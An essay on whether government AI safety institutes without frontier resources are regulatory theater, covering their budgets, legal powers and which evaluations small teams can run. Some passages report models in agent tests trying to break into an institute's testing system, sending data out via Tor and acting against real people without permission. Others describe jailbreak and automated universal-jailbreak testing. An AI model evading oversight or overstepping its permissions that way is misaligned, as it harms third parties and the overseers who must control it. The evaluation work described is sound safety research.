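# Whether Government AI Safety Institutes Without Frontier Resources Are Regulatory Theater

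## What government AI safety institutes are and how small most of them are

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that studies and tests advanced AI systems, usually without any power to regulate them. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and about a dozen other governments, including the European Union, have since founded one or joined the international network that links them. Official names vary and change. The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026.

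These institutes study companies that have far more money than they do, and in most countries they see an unreleased model only if the company agrees. Some critics call this regulatory theater, meaning a show of checking that could not catch a false claim. Defenders reply that even a small institute gives a government knowledge it would otherwise lack and a base to build on. How well the charge fits depends first on what the institutes do and what resources they have.

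### What an institute does

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) groups the British, American and Japanese institutes together. All three are technical government institutions with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI but no regulatory powers. Their work covers research, standards and cooperation, and evaluations are central to it.

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Institutes mostly focus on frontier models, the most capable of their time, which come from a few frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They usually test for dangers to public or national security, such as whether a model could help someone break into computer systems or make a biological weapon. This takes a lot of work. According to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, testers first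 have to build tasks that resemble the real danger, sometimes with weapons specialists from other agencies. They then try the model with different software tools, which strongly affect how well it performs. Afterwards they read hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning to check whether it succeeded by brute force or failed only because the question was faulty.

Pre-release access lets an institute test a model before its developer makes it public, when a finding can still lead to a repair. In May 2026, CAISI reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and said that developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Testers can use these versions to measure what a model can do in cases where the public version might refuse.

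The public often learns of these tests through a system card, the developer's own report of a model's test results and safety measures, including what outside testers found. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for its Mythos and Fable models both list vulnerabilities that UK AISI discovered, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article on the AI policy news site Transformer.

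Staff spend much of their time on the other functions. According to the AI Security Institute's *About* page, UK AISI researches how to keep control of AI systems that do not behave as intended, gives out more than £15 million in grants, and releases much of its testing software for anyone to use. IAPS, the think tank behind the paper by Araujo and colleagues, notes that the institutes differ on standards. The Japanese and American bodies develop light-touch standard procedures, while the EU's sets standards that feed into regulation. The institutes also share findings with each other and pass them between governments, companies and researchers.

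### From Bletchley to an international network

The model for these institutes comes from the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Britain turned the Frontier AI Taskforce it had set up that spring into its institute, and the United States announced its own at the same meeting. Japan, Singapore and the European Union followed in early 2024 (CSIS, *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, 2024). The European Commission gave the task to its AI Office instead of founding a new body. The office's main job is to enforce the AI Act, the EU's law on AI.

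In May 2024, at a second summit in Seoul, the US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo launched an international network of the institutes. Its founding members were the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, Kenya and Australia. Germany and Italy signed the founding statement but were not founding members. The members first met in San Francisco that November, aiming to share research and develop tests together. Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have since set up their own institutes, according to CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank. By February 2026 the AI Security Institute was calling the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a name that does not include the word "safety".

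Nearly all these bodies were created without regulatory powers, probably for several reasons. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 comparison from the Centre for Future Generations, describes a reactive strategy, in which a government that cannot tell where a technology is heading gathers information before it acts. Most institutes fit that description, while the AI Act fits the opposite, proactive strategy of steering the technology by rule from the start. An institute with no legal right to see a company's model also depends on the company's goodwill, which may be harder to win if the institute can fine the company. The Centre raised this as a possible problem for the EU AI Office and for the Labour Party's 2024 plan for binding rules in Britain.

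Another, simpler reason is that a minister can announce a research unit and start hiring, whereas powers of inspection need a statute. The American body still had no statute in July 2026, though a bill to write it into law had passed a House committee, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

### Four ways of falling short

A sub-frontier institute has far less compute, specialist staff or model access than the developers it studies. Legal power is a fourth factor, because a right to demand information can make up for some of these shortages.

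Compute is the processing capacity needed to train and test AI. UK AISI has good access to it for a public body. According to UKRI's *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource*, the government promised the institute's predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, priority access to a new national research facility. The institute now reports priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing, but that is the value of a whole national programme it shares with other users. One of the programme's machines, Dawn in Cambridge, has 1,024 graphics processors, according to the government guidance *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, and small and medium organisations can also apply for time on the facility. Other institutes would have less compute. The Institute for Progress estimated that a fully equipped American institute would cost up to $84 million a year, with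 compute set at 8% of the cost of staff and overheads, or under $7 million.

Specialist staff are scarce because the developers want the same people. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee in July 2026 that experts in testing could easily earn more in the private sector. The Institute for Progress assumes a government salary of about $195,000 for a technical expert and a full cost of about $350,000. The American body had around $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year. At that rate the money would pay for about 43 people, before any spending on compute or outside contracts. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* lists six small teams, and none was hiring at the end of September 2026. (NIST is the US standards agency, of which CAISSI forms part.)

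With black-box access, a tester sends the model questions and reads the answers, much as a customer would. White-box access also lets the tester examine the model's internal workings. *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 post on the OECD's AI policy site, warns that thorough evaluation may need more than black-box access. Whether testers see the model before or after the fine-tuning that shapes its behaviour also matters. Testers don't need permission to examine open-weight models, since anyone can download their trained parameters.

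The EU AI Office has the legal power to demand information from developers and to penalise those that refuse. None of the other bodies that the Centre for Future Generations compared in 2024 had regulatory powers.

An institute can be strong in one respect and weak in another. The EU AI Office had legal guarantees of access to models in 2024, but more than 100 days after its launch it had not hired a head for its AI safety unit or a chief scientist. UK AISI has experienced staff and early access to leading models, but it cannot compel anyone to do anything.

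### Budgets, staff, compute and legal basis

The table gives the latest figure for each body, with its date. Many figures are from 2024, when several of the institutes barely existed, and may have changed since.

| Body | Budget | Staff | Compute | Legal basis | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | £66m a year (2026) | 100+ technical staff (2026) | Priority access to over £1.5bn of public compute (2026) | Research unit in a government department; no regulatory powers | AI Security Institute; Transformer |
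| US | $10m a year plus a $10m loan over two years, so about $15m (fiscal 2026) | Under a third of UK AISI's (July 2026) | Unknown | Unit of NIST; no statute of its own (July 2026); voluntary agreements with developers | Institute for Progress; Transformer; FedScoop |
| Japan | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Under a public IT agency; no regulatory powers (2024) | Centre for Future Generations |
| South Korea | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; plans announced in May 2024 | CSIS |
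| Singapore | S$50m set-up grant (2022); annual figure unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Existing research centre with a new task; no regulatory powers (2024) | Centre for Future Generations |
| Canada | C$50m over five years from 2024, about C$10m a year | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Centre for Future Generations |
| France | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Programme of two public research bodies; no regulatory powers (2024) | Centre for Future Generations |
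| India | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; not a founding member of the network | CSIS |
| Australia | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; no dedicated body yet in 2024 | *AI Safety Institutes* |
| EU AI Office | €46.5m set-up funding (2024); annual figure unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Enforces the AI Act | Centre for Future Generations |

Outside Britain and the United States, outsiders have a hard time finding out how many people an institute employs or what computing hardware it can use, which makes it hard to judge what its tests are worth.

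Published comparisons of the British and American budgets differ mostly in whether they count the loan. The Associated Press (2026), in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House*, counted only the $10 million that Congress appropriates and put the American budget at about one-eighth of the British. Transformer included the loan and made the British budget almost six times as large as the American one. Both ratios imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported an additional £120 million for UK AISI in October 2026 but gave no period for the money, so the annual figure in the table leaves it out.

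Even the British sum is small compared with what the developers can spare. In the same month, OpenAI and Anthropic pledged a British biosecurity initiative up to £200 million in credits for using their models, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. That is about three times UK AISI's yearly budget. Credits presumably cost the companies less than their face value, so the comparison is rough, but the pledge is a tiny part of what either company spends.

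### The British ceiling and the American exception

Mint's *AI oversight*, a September 2026 opinion piece, calls UK AISI the world's best-funded agency for testing cutting-edge models. It has drawn senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and when Anthropic held back Claude Mythos as too dangerous for release, the institute was, by CEPA's account, the only body outside the United States with access to judge it. UK AISI is therefore the upper bound for the group on compute, staff and access. If it lacks the resources or access to check a claim, a smaller institute almost certainly does too. Its successes are a much poorer guide to what smaller institutes can do, because one with C$10 million a year could not repeat most of them. The EU AI Office has far more legal power than UK AISI.

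The American institute is small by the same measures. The Institute for Progress, which argues for a larger budget, estimates that the American institute needs at least $26 million a year to contribute meaningfully, well above what it has. But the US government has jurisdiction over the main developers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI are all American companies, and all five give the institute early access to their models under voluntary agreements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

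The government behind those agreements can give orders. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, the institute's parent, ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its two most advanced models on national security grounds, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year as Trump's China AI fight reignites*. The block lasted nearly three weeks, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. The British government could restrict what Anthropic sells in Britain, but it could not impose a block like this one. However, the power belongs to the department, and nobody in the federal government has a legal duty to heed the institute. The institute's staff seem to have tested the model days before the order, and Transformer concluded that their results had little influence on the outcome.

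## What regulatory theater means and how the charge is argued

Critics who call an institute regulatory theater are accusing it of leading people to trust a company's claims more, although its work gives them no good reason to. This is a more specific charge than weakness, since an institute is weak if a government can ignore its results. Whether the charge is true depends on what the institute's tests can reveal, how others describe them, and what the public comes to believe as a result.

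### Three conditions

An arrangement is regulatory theater if it meets three conditions:

1. Someone presents it as a check on a claim.
2. The check would come out much the same whether the claim was true or false.
3. The arrangement reassures its audience more than the check warrants.

The claim might be a developer's statement that its new model cannot help an amateur make a biological weapon. A minister, the head of the institute, or the developer may present the arrangement as a check. The developer can do this by mentioning the institute's testing in a system card.

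Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, makes the condition about the check's outcome more exact. To use invented numbers, suppose an observer thinks a claim is 80% likely to be true, which is odds of 4 to 1. If the claim passes the check, the observer should multiply those odds by the chance that a true claim passes divided by the chance that a false one does. If 95% of true claims and 90% of false ones pass, this ratio is about 1.06, and the observer should move from 80% to about 81%. If only 30% of false claims pass, the ratio is about 3.2, and the observer should move to about 93%. An observer who moves to 93% after the first kind of check is far more confident than the result justifies.

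"Much the same" has no sharp threshold, so some cases will be borderline. Whether an institute's work is theater can also vary from claim to claim. An institute might have a good test of whether users can get around a model's safeguards but a nearly worthless test of whether the model would deceive its operators. Its work would then be a real check on the first claim and possibly theater on the second.

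### Related ideas

The phrase "regulatory theater" echoes "security theater", which, according to Popik's *Security Theater*, the security expert Bruce Schneier first used in his 2003 book *Beyond Fear*. Schneier (2009), in *Beyond Security Theater*, defined it as measures that make people feel more secure without improving their security. His examples include photo ID checks in office buildings and the National Guard troops who stood in American airports with unloaded guns after the September 2001 attacks. Schneier was writing about guards, who may fail to stop an attacker, whereas regulatory theater concerns checks on what somebody claims, which fail when their results give no information.

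*In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007) argues that security theater is sometimes justified, and gives the example of a hospital that put radio tags on newborn babies to prevent abduction. Kidnappers had taken about 233 infants in the United States in 22 years, or one in 375,000 births, while one infant in 145 died of other causes. Schneier thought the tags were there mainly to calm mothers, and he approved because the mothers were more afraid than they needed to be. He objected to theater that makes people feel safer than they are.

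Hospitals know how often babies are abducted, so they can say how worried a mother should be. No comparable figure exists for the dangers of advanced AI, and people disagree widely about whether the public worries too much or too little. The definition therefore compares how reassured the audience is with what the check showed and leaves out the true level of danger, so an empty check is theater even if the model happens to be safe.

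The political scientist Murray Edelman wanted to know why the public stays quiet about business regulation that does little for it. In *Symbols and Political Quiescence*, Edelman (1960) distinguished two things a group may want from a policy: resources, such as goods or freedom to act, and symbols that suggest the government has dealt with a threat. A group that gets only the symbols may still be satisfied. In *The State as a Provider of Symbolic Outputs*, Edelman (1973) gave the example of gas and electricity prices. He expected mass protests if private companies raised their rates every year or two without supervision, but few people complain in public when a state commission permits the same increases. He thought people were most eager for this reassurance when the issues were ambiguous and anxiety was widespread, which describes the politics of advanced AI fairly well.

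Edelman added that misleading symbols "need not be deliberately deceptive", and that the most powerful ones come from people who believe in them. The definition of regulatory theater likewise does not depend on intent, so it can apply to an institute whose tests are worthless even if the minister responsible sincerely believes in it.

But a symbolic policy can also have real effects, and Edelman allowed for acts that are only partly symbolic. *Symbolic Policy*, an academic study of how European governments responded to Covid-19 and to the 2015 terrorist attacks in France, treats symbols as something all politicians use. So a critic who shows that launching an institute was symbolic still has to show that the institute's testing is empty.

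In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) explained why organisations adopt departments and procedures whose value nobody has shown. Society regards certain structures as proper, and an organisation that adopts them gains legitimacy and money whether or not they work. The organisation then keeps its official structure apart from its daily work, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling, and avoids measuring results. In their examples, hospitals try to ignore information on cure rates, and schools play down measures of achievement. Staff and outsiders assume that everyone is acting in good faith. Meyer and Rowan called this confidence "in no way fraudulent", since it can get people to do their best in an awkward situation.

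Ceremonial conformity could explain why about a dozen governments followed the British and American lead so quickly. DiMaggio and Powell (1983) argued that organisations in the same field often grow alike as each tries sensibly to deal with uncertainty. However, a government that founds an institute because its neighbours have one may still end up with testers who find problems. Meyer and Rowan's argument implies that a purely ceremonial institute would avoid measuring its own success. A critic could therefore check whether an institute tracks, for example, how often its tests missed a danger that later came to light.

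Michael Power, an accounting scholar, came closer to describing regulatory theater because he wrote about checks. His book *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* described how auditing in Britain and North America had spread since the early 1980s from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment. According to a case study for REF, the British assessment of university research, he found a gap between what people expected auditors to control and what they could. For example, value-for-money auditors promised to examine whether policies worked but tended to examine costs and measurable outputs. An AI safety institute could go wrong in the same way if it reported a model's score on a convenient test when the public wanted to know whether the model was dangerous.

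In *The audit society – second thoughts*, Power (2000) conceded that many of his claims needed more empirical support, and that researchers still had to show that the growth of auditing was more than a British phenomenon. He also wrote in The Independent that strict outside checks were necessary because fraud and waste would flourish without them. But he complained that a narrow kind of audit had pushed out other kinds of accountability, such as more local and face-to-face ones. The critics of AI safety institutes make a similar complaint when they say that voluntary testing pushes out law.

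A government can also copy the outward form of a successful institution without reproducing what it does. In *Looking Like a State*, the development researchers Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012) called this isomorphic mimicry. In the Solomon Islands, an international mission built a modern, multimillion-dollar courthouse that the courts used twice in its first year while a backlog of 800 cases kept growing. Unlike regulatory theater, mimicry requires an original to copy and can happen in an institution that checks nobody's claims. UK AISI had no earlier institute to imitate, so it can hardly be a mimic, but its tests could still be empty. A later institute with a similar mission statement and a handful of staff fits the description of a mimic better.

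In regulatory capture, an agency comes to serve the companies it should be regulating. Edelman (1973) cited decades of studies which concluded that price regulators had become captives of the companies they regulated and supplied them with justifications for higher rates. Capture can produce theater, because a captured institute might be able to catch a false claim and approve it anyway. Theater can also result when honest staff lack the access to test anything. Baxter, writing about financial regulation in the *Wake Forest Law Review*, called capture "a very unsteady concept" because it is often hard to tell who has captured whom.

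Plain weakness is the easiest of these conditions to mistake for theater. A weak institute misses false claims, but it need not mislead anyone, because its reports can state what its staff could not test and readers can discount them accordingly. Pritchett and colleagues described one cause of weakness, premature load bearing, in which outsiders give a young organisation tasks that are too complex for it, too soon. An institute overloaded in this way might do well with a lighter load, but a mimic might still do badly. Weak institutes need money, staff and access, whereas theater can end without any of these if the people who describe the testing as a check stop doing so or say what it left out.

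### Three test cases

Three imaginary bodies show how the definition works when the answer isn't obvious.

An institute can be a real check for one audience and theater for another. Suppose it has excellent testers but may not publish anything. Its results depend on whether the developer's claim is true, so the check is real for the minister who reads them. The public learns only that the institute tested the model, and would learn the same after a terrible result. If the developer advertises the testing, the public gets reassurance but no information, and the arrangement is theater for them. This changes if bad results have visible consequences, such as when developers usually repair what the testers find or a government delays the release until they do. The public then learns something from the release itself.

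An institute that only summarises other people's findings, and says so, is not theater, however small its staff, because nobody is presenting its work as a check. A developer might still benefit by pointing out that an official government report describes its safety research. That would be legitimation, which means making a claim more believable by associating it with a public body, beyond what the body has verified. If the developer told the public that the government had verified its research, the developer would be turning an honest summary into theater. The institute could stop this with a public correction.

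A regulator that can fine developers for false safety reports but employs nobody able to evaluate them would treat true and false reports the same way. If the public trusts the regulator because of its powers, this is theater. Legal powers therefore don't protect an agency from the charge. The price commissions that Edelman described also had legal powers.

The threat of a fine might still do some good, because a developer may tell the truth for fear that an accident or a former employee will later expose a lie. A filed report would then be somewhat better evidence than an unsupervised one, even though the regulator's staff added nothing by receiving it. The EU AI Office had a much milder version of this problem in 2024, while key technical posts were still vacant.

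### The argument step by step

The charge against sub-frontier institutes has three premises and leads to two conclusions.

1. A sub-frontier institute cannot independently check developers' claims.
2. Its involvement still makes those claims more believable.

So the institute is regulatory theater.

3. The reassurance delays or replaces binding rules.

So the institute does net harm.

The conclusion that the institute is theater follows almost directly from the definition. If its staff cannot check a claim, their verdict will be much the same whether the claim is true or false, so any trust the verdict adds is undeserved. The argument also assumes that someone presents the institute's work as a check. Critics can usually show this by pointing to developers' system cards, which mention the tests. But the assumption fails for the institute that openly summarises other people's findings.

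This conclusion does not depend on Premise 3. An institute that could not check anything would give the public empty reassurance whether a parliament passed a strict AI law next month or had never considered one. Evidence about whether institutes slow legislation therefore cannot settle whether they are theater.

The claim of net harm does need premise 3. Theater can be harmless, and Schneier's hospital tags may even have been useful, so a critic has to say what harm the reassurance does. In this argument the harm is displacement, meaning that a weaker arrangement replaces or delays binding rules. A critic could name a different harm, such as businesses relying on an unsafe model because they trust the testing, but that would be another premise needing its own evidence. The critic also has to weigh the harm against any good the institute does. An institute that delayed a law by a few months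 might still be worth having if it did something else valuable.

An institute could also delay binding rules without being theater. One with excellent tests might delay them more effectively than one with poor tests, because ministers could cite it in good conscience as a reason to wait. A defender who proves that an institute can test well has therefore answered the charge of theater, but still has to show that the institute does no harm.

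### Which step each reply attacks

Defenders of the institutes can reply at several points, and the replies are not interchangeable.

| Reply | What it denies | What may remain if the reply is right |
|---|---|---|
| Institutes can test some claims with modest resources, or get enough access by agreement | Premise 1 | Theater about the claims they cannot test |
| Audiences understand the limits of the tests and don't trust developers more because of them | Premise 2 | A weak institute |
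| Institutes don't slow legislation down, or even help it along | Premise 3 | Theater without displacement |
| Agenda-setting: institutes change which dangers governments pay attention to | That checking claims is an institute's only function | Empty tests in a useful institute |
| Information: institutes carry knowledge between governments, companies and researchers | That checking claims is an institute's only function | Empty tests in a useful institute |
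| Option value: a government can expand a small institute later | That checking claims is an institute's only function | Empty tests now, perhaps good ones later |

Defenders who deny premise 1 need to specify which claims they mean. UK AISI found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which shows that some tests can reveal problems. A claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability is much harder to check. Testers who fail to find the ability may have looked in the wrong way or for too short a time, and a small institute can make fewer attempts. A few good tests would narrow the charge to the claims that an institute cannot test, which may include the most important ones.

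The dispute over premise 2 is about what people believe, so better tests won't settle it. Even if an institute lists every limitation in its report, readers may see only a headline that the government has tested the model. Or the public may not notice the testing, in which case it reassures nobody and the institute is merely weak.

Defenders who appeal to agenda-setting, information or option value can accept that an institute's tests are empty. They dispute the critic's step from "the testing is theater" to "the institute is theater", which would be sound if institutes did nothing but test. An institute that tests nothing well might still warn a minister about a danger that other officials had missed, or share what it knows with another government. A critic who argues that an institute does net harm also has to count these benefits.

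Much of this work would be hard for outsiders to see. That is not suspicious in itself, since Schneier thought the measures that work against terrorism, such as intelligence and investigation, are largely invisible. But it makes the benefits easy to exaggerate, so a defender who relies on them should be able to name decisions that would have been different without the institute.

Option value is the value of keeping a small capacity now so that a government can expand it if it needs to. A defender can make this argument while granting that an institute achieves almost nothing today, but it works only if the institute can grow. Pritchett and colleagues give some reason to doubt that it can. When outsiders reward an organisation for looking modern, it has little incentive to become competent, and it may get stuck in what they call a capability trap. They calculated that the 15 weakest states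 in their data, at their past rate of progress, would need an average of 672 years to reach Singapore's level of competence.

That figure is a straight-line projection for whole states, so it is a poor guide to how fast a single well-funded agency can grow. UK AISI built up its technical staff within three years. But not every small agency grows, and impatience can stop one from growing. Pritchett and colleagues warned that unrealistic early demands deprive a young organisation of the political support it needs. A government that wants its institute to be able to grow may have to ask less of it at first, and admit publicly how little the institute can yet check.

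## What an institute can test without frontier compute or a large staff

The first premise of the charge is that an institute without frontier resources cannot independently check developers' claims, partly because it lacks compute and specialists. These shortages affect some tests much more than others. Training a frontier model takes enormous compute, but testing one mostly means running it, which takes far less. Staff time is usually the tighter limit, because people have to write the tests, run them safely and read what the model did.

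### Questions and answers

The cheapest test is a set of several hundred questions that a model answers and software marks. Most of the work is writing good questions and measuring how well people answer them. UK AISI reports that experts averaged 48% on its private chemistry set and 38% on its private biology set. Frontier models have since far surpassed the experts in biology. Such a test can refute a claim that a model lacks expert knowledge, but it shows much less about whether the model could help someone use that knowledge in a laboratory.

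A small team can also use test questions to check a developer's published scores. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) examined an open-weight model from a Chinese company. To check that it had set the model up properly, CAISI first reproduced Z.ai's own results on two public tests, one of graduate-level science and one of competition mathematics. Set-up details matter even on tests like these, since the model scored 5–10% lower on other mathematics tests when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai had written.

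### Attempts to defeat safeguards

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. Testing for jailbreaks takes little compute. CAISI wrote 30 malicious hacking requests and tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on each model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests, with or without a jailbreak. But it refused none of ten longer tasks that involved building working attacks on the software inside the Chrome browser.

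A few skilled people can refute a claim that safeguards work, because one successful attack is enough. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, in models from xAI and Google, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Showing that safeguards hold is much harder. In February 2026, UK AISI published an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A team that tried only publicly known jailbreaks could have approved a system that this method would defeat.

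### Long tasks in simulated networks

An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. To test agents, UK AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines, and told models to take it over. The attack has 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

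In May, UK AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts at attacking one test network. It also finished 3 of 10 attempts at Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had completed before. Neither network had defenders, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms, so UK AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended organisation.

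Running these tests is cheap. The institute let each attempt use up to 100 million tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that an attempt of that length cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model. Ten attempts with Opus 4.6 would cost about $850, a little over half of what one technical expert costs the American government per working day, based on the Institute for Progress's figures.

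Testers who set token limits too low can badly underestimate a model. According to UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model could finish The Last Ones on fewer than 30 million tokens. With a limit of 10 million, Mythos Preview would have failed, as much weaker models did, and the test would not have exposed a false claim that it could not complete the attack. The same problem affects shorter tasks. When the institute raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the longest hacking task the best models could do reliably rose from about 2 hours of expert work to about 14.

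Longer tasks will cost more to test, since work that takes a person a week may take a model billions of tokens. Testers can avoid some of this spending. UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduced a free tool that ends a test once the result is precise enough, which saved 57–97% of the planned runs in trials on public tests. The tool requires more runs when a model almost never succeeds, because testers may be looking for that rare success.

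Labor is the larger cost. Specialists have to build the networks, and someone has to find out how long human experts take to complete the tasks. UK AISI timed experts on just over a third of its shorter hacking tasks and relied on estimates for the others.

Agent tests also need good security. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a faulty test in which a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own testing system. On 28 July 2026, security monitoring detected data leaving another testing system through the anonymity network Tor, the AI Security Institute reported. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access, and it found that agents had acted against real people and organisations without permission. If this can happen at an institute with more than 100 technical staff, a team of 20 should probably keep its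 agents offline, although it would then learn less about what an attacker with an internet connection could do.

### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models suit a small institute because it can test them without anyone's permission. In July 2026, UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models that had come out 4 to 7 months earlier. For open-weight models from January to September 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months.

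Most of the evidence came from 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. The easiest required only a general technical background, and the hardest required at least ten years of cybersecurity experience. Each model attempted each task five times. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The institute also ran both models on The Last Ones. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been the best closed model at hacking. DeepSeek's lag on long attacks was therefore probably greater than the headline range suggests. Neither model came close to Mythos Preview. UK AISI treated the network results as weaker evidence because it has few networks. It also made no special effort to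 get the best performance from the open models.

CAISI, which has less than a third of UK AISI's staff, also compared GLM-5.2 with other models and judged its hacking ability equal to that of Opus 4.6. It rented its processors from cloud providers and dated its report about three weeks after the model's release. The two institutes used mostly different tests, so their agreement is unlikely to come from a quirk of one test. According to The Decoder, they later found in a joint evaluation that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, had overtaken GLM-5.2 but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

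Comparisons like these also require testing closed models, which is harder for an outsider. The nonprofit SaferAI could not finish its hacking test on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so many tasks, according to The Next Web. CAISI avoided most refusals because it had versions of several closed models with some safeguards switched off.

### Participants, weights and documents

Researchers can answer some questions only by watching people use a model. UK AISI has run large experiments on how chatbots persuade people, and Science published them in December 2025. Such studies need hardly any compute, but researchers have to recruit participants and may need months. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so a study that began with one model could easily end after its replacement came out. Findings about models in general would stay useful longer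 than findings about one model.

Smaller institutes may have an advantage in languages that the large ones neglect. In a challenge in Singapore, participants from 14 countries tried to get AI applications to leak data in English and regional languages. Protection was inadequate across languages, according to the summary that appears with Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

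Testers who have a model's weights can also train it further to see whether a safeguard survives. In October 2026, UK AISI reported on open-weight protein models whose developers had left dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering worked, but further training could sometimes undo it. A few engineers with rented processors could run a similar experiment on a small model. The largest open-weight models need supercomputer-scale equipment just to run, and testing a closed model this way would require its developer to give testers access to the weights.

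A few senior experts can review a developer's own safety evidence without any compute. Developers sometimes present this evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The experts can spot tests with too few attempts or conclusions that don't follow from the evidence. However, if they see only what the company hands over, they will struggle to find results that it left out.

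### What twenty people could repeat

The table compares the kinds of test. The times are rough estimates, and the last column assumes 20 technical staff who have a good enough version of the model.

| Kind of test | Compute | People and time | Could 20 people do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Very little | Subject experts to write private questions; days to run | Yes |
| Attempts to defeat safeguards | Little | A few skilled attackers; days or weeks | Yes, to find a weakness; no, to show there is none |
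| Long agent tasks | About $85 an attempt with Opus 4.6 at 100 million tokens | Network builders, security staff and readers; months to build | Yes, in one or two fields, with borrowed tests |
| Experiments with participants | Very little | Researchers and recruits; months | One or two at a time |
| Altering weights | Rented processors, and very many for the largest models | A few engineers; weeks | Yes, for smaller open-weight models |
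| Expert reading | None | A few senior experts; days or weeks | Yes, if the developer supplies the evidence |

UK AISI was once about this size. It reported that by February 2024 it had hired 23 researchers and begun testing models before release. In May 2024, with just over 30 technical researchers, it published results from testing leading models on hacking, chemistry, biology, agent tasks and safeguards. But the job was easier then, because the best models could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks. A team of the same size would be able to test much less of what leading models can do now.

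South Korea's institute shows that a smaller body can evaluate many models. It had evaluated 42 by August 2026, including some for hacking ability, according to Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026), although all of them were already public. The count is weak evidence of the evaluations' quality. The institute's first published evaluation found that a model from the Korean company Kakao scored higher on safety than Llama 3.1 and Mistral 0.3, according to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025). Both models were more than a year old by then, so the comparison was fairly easy for Kakao to win.

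### Hiring and shared tools

Based on the Institute for Progress's estimate of what an expert costs, a team of 20 would cost $7 million a year, roughly the Canadian institute's entire budget. A government that can afford the positions may still lose candidates to better-paid jobs in industry.

UK AISI worked around this by recruiting senior people from the developers, opening an office in San Francisco, offering bounties to outsiders who designed new tests, and agreeing with its American counterpart to exchange experts. A smaller institute could copy the bounties fairly easily, but an office in San Francisco would use up much of its budget. Turnover is also worse for a small team, because losing its only biologist could end its work on biology.

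Shared software reduces the disruption when a staff member leaves. In May 2024, UK AISI released Inspect, a free toolkit for setting up and running tests and recording the results. A companion collection has more than 200 ready-made tests. The research group Apollo Research gave up its own software after a three-month trial of Inspect, and other government institutes use it too, according to UK AISI. CAISI used it for part of its work on GLM-5.2. More than 240 people have contributed to the code, so it doesn't depend on one institute's staff.

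Testers who use Inspect still need secure machines to run untrusted code, a way to control what they spend, and compute to host open-weight models. UK AISI published a guide to these parts of the work in June 2026.

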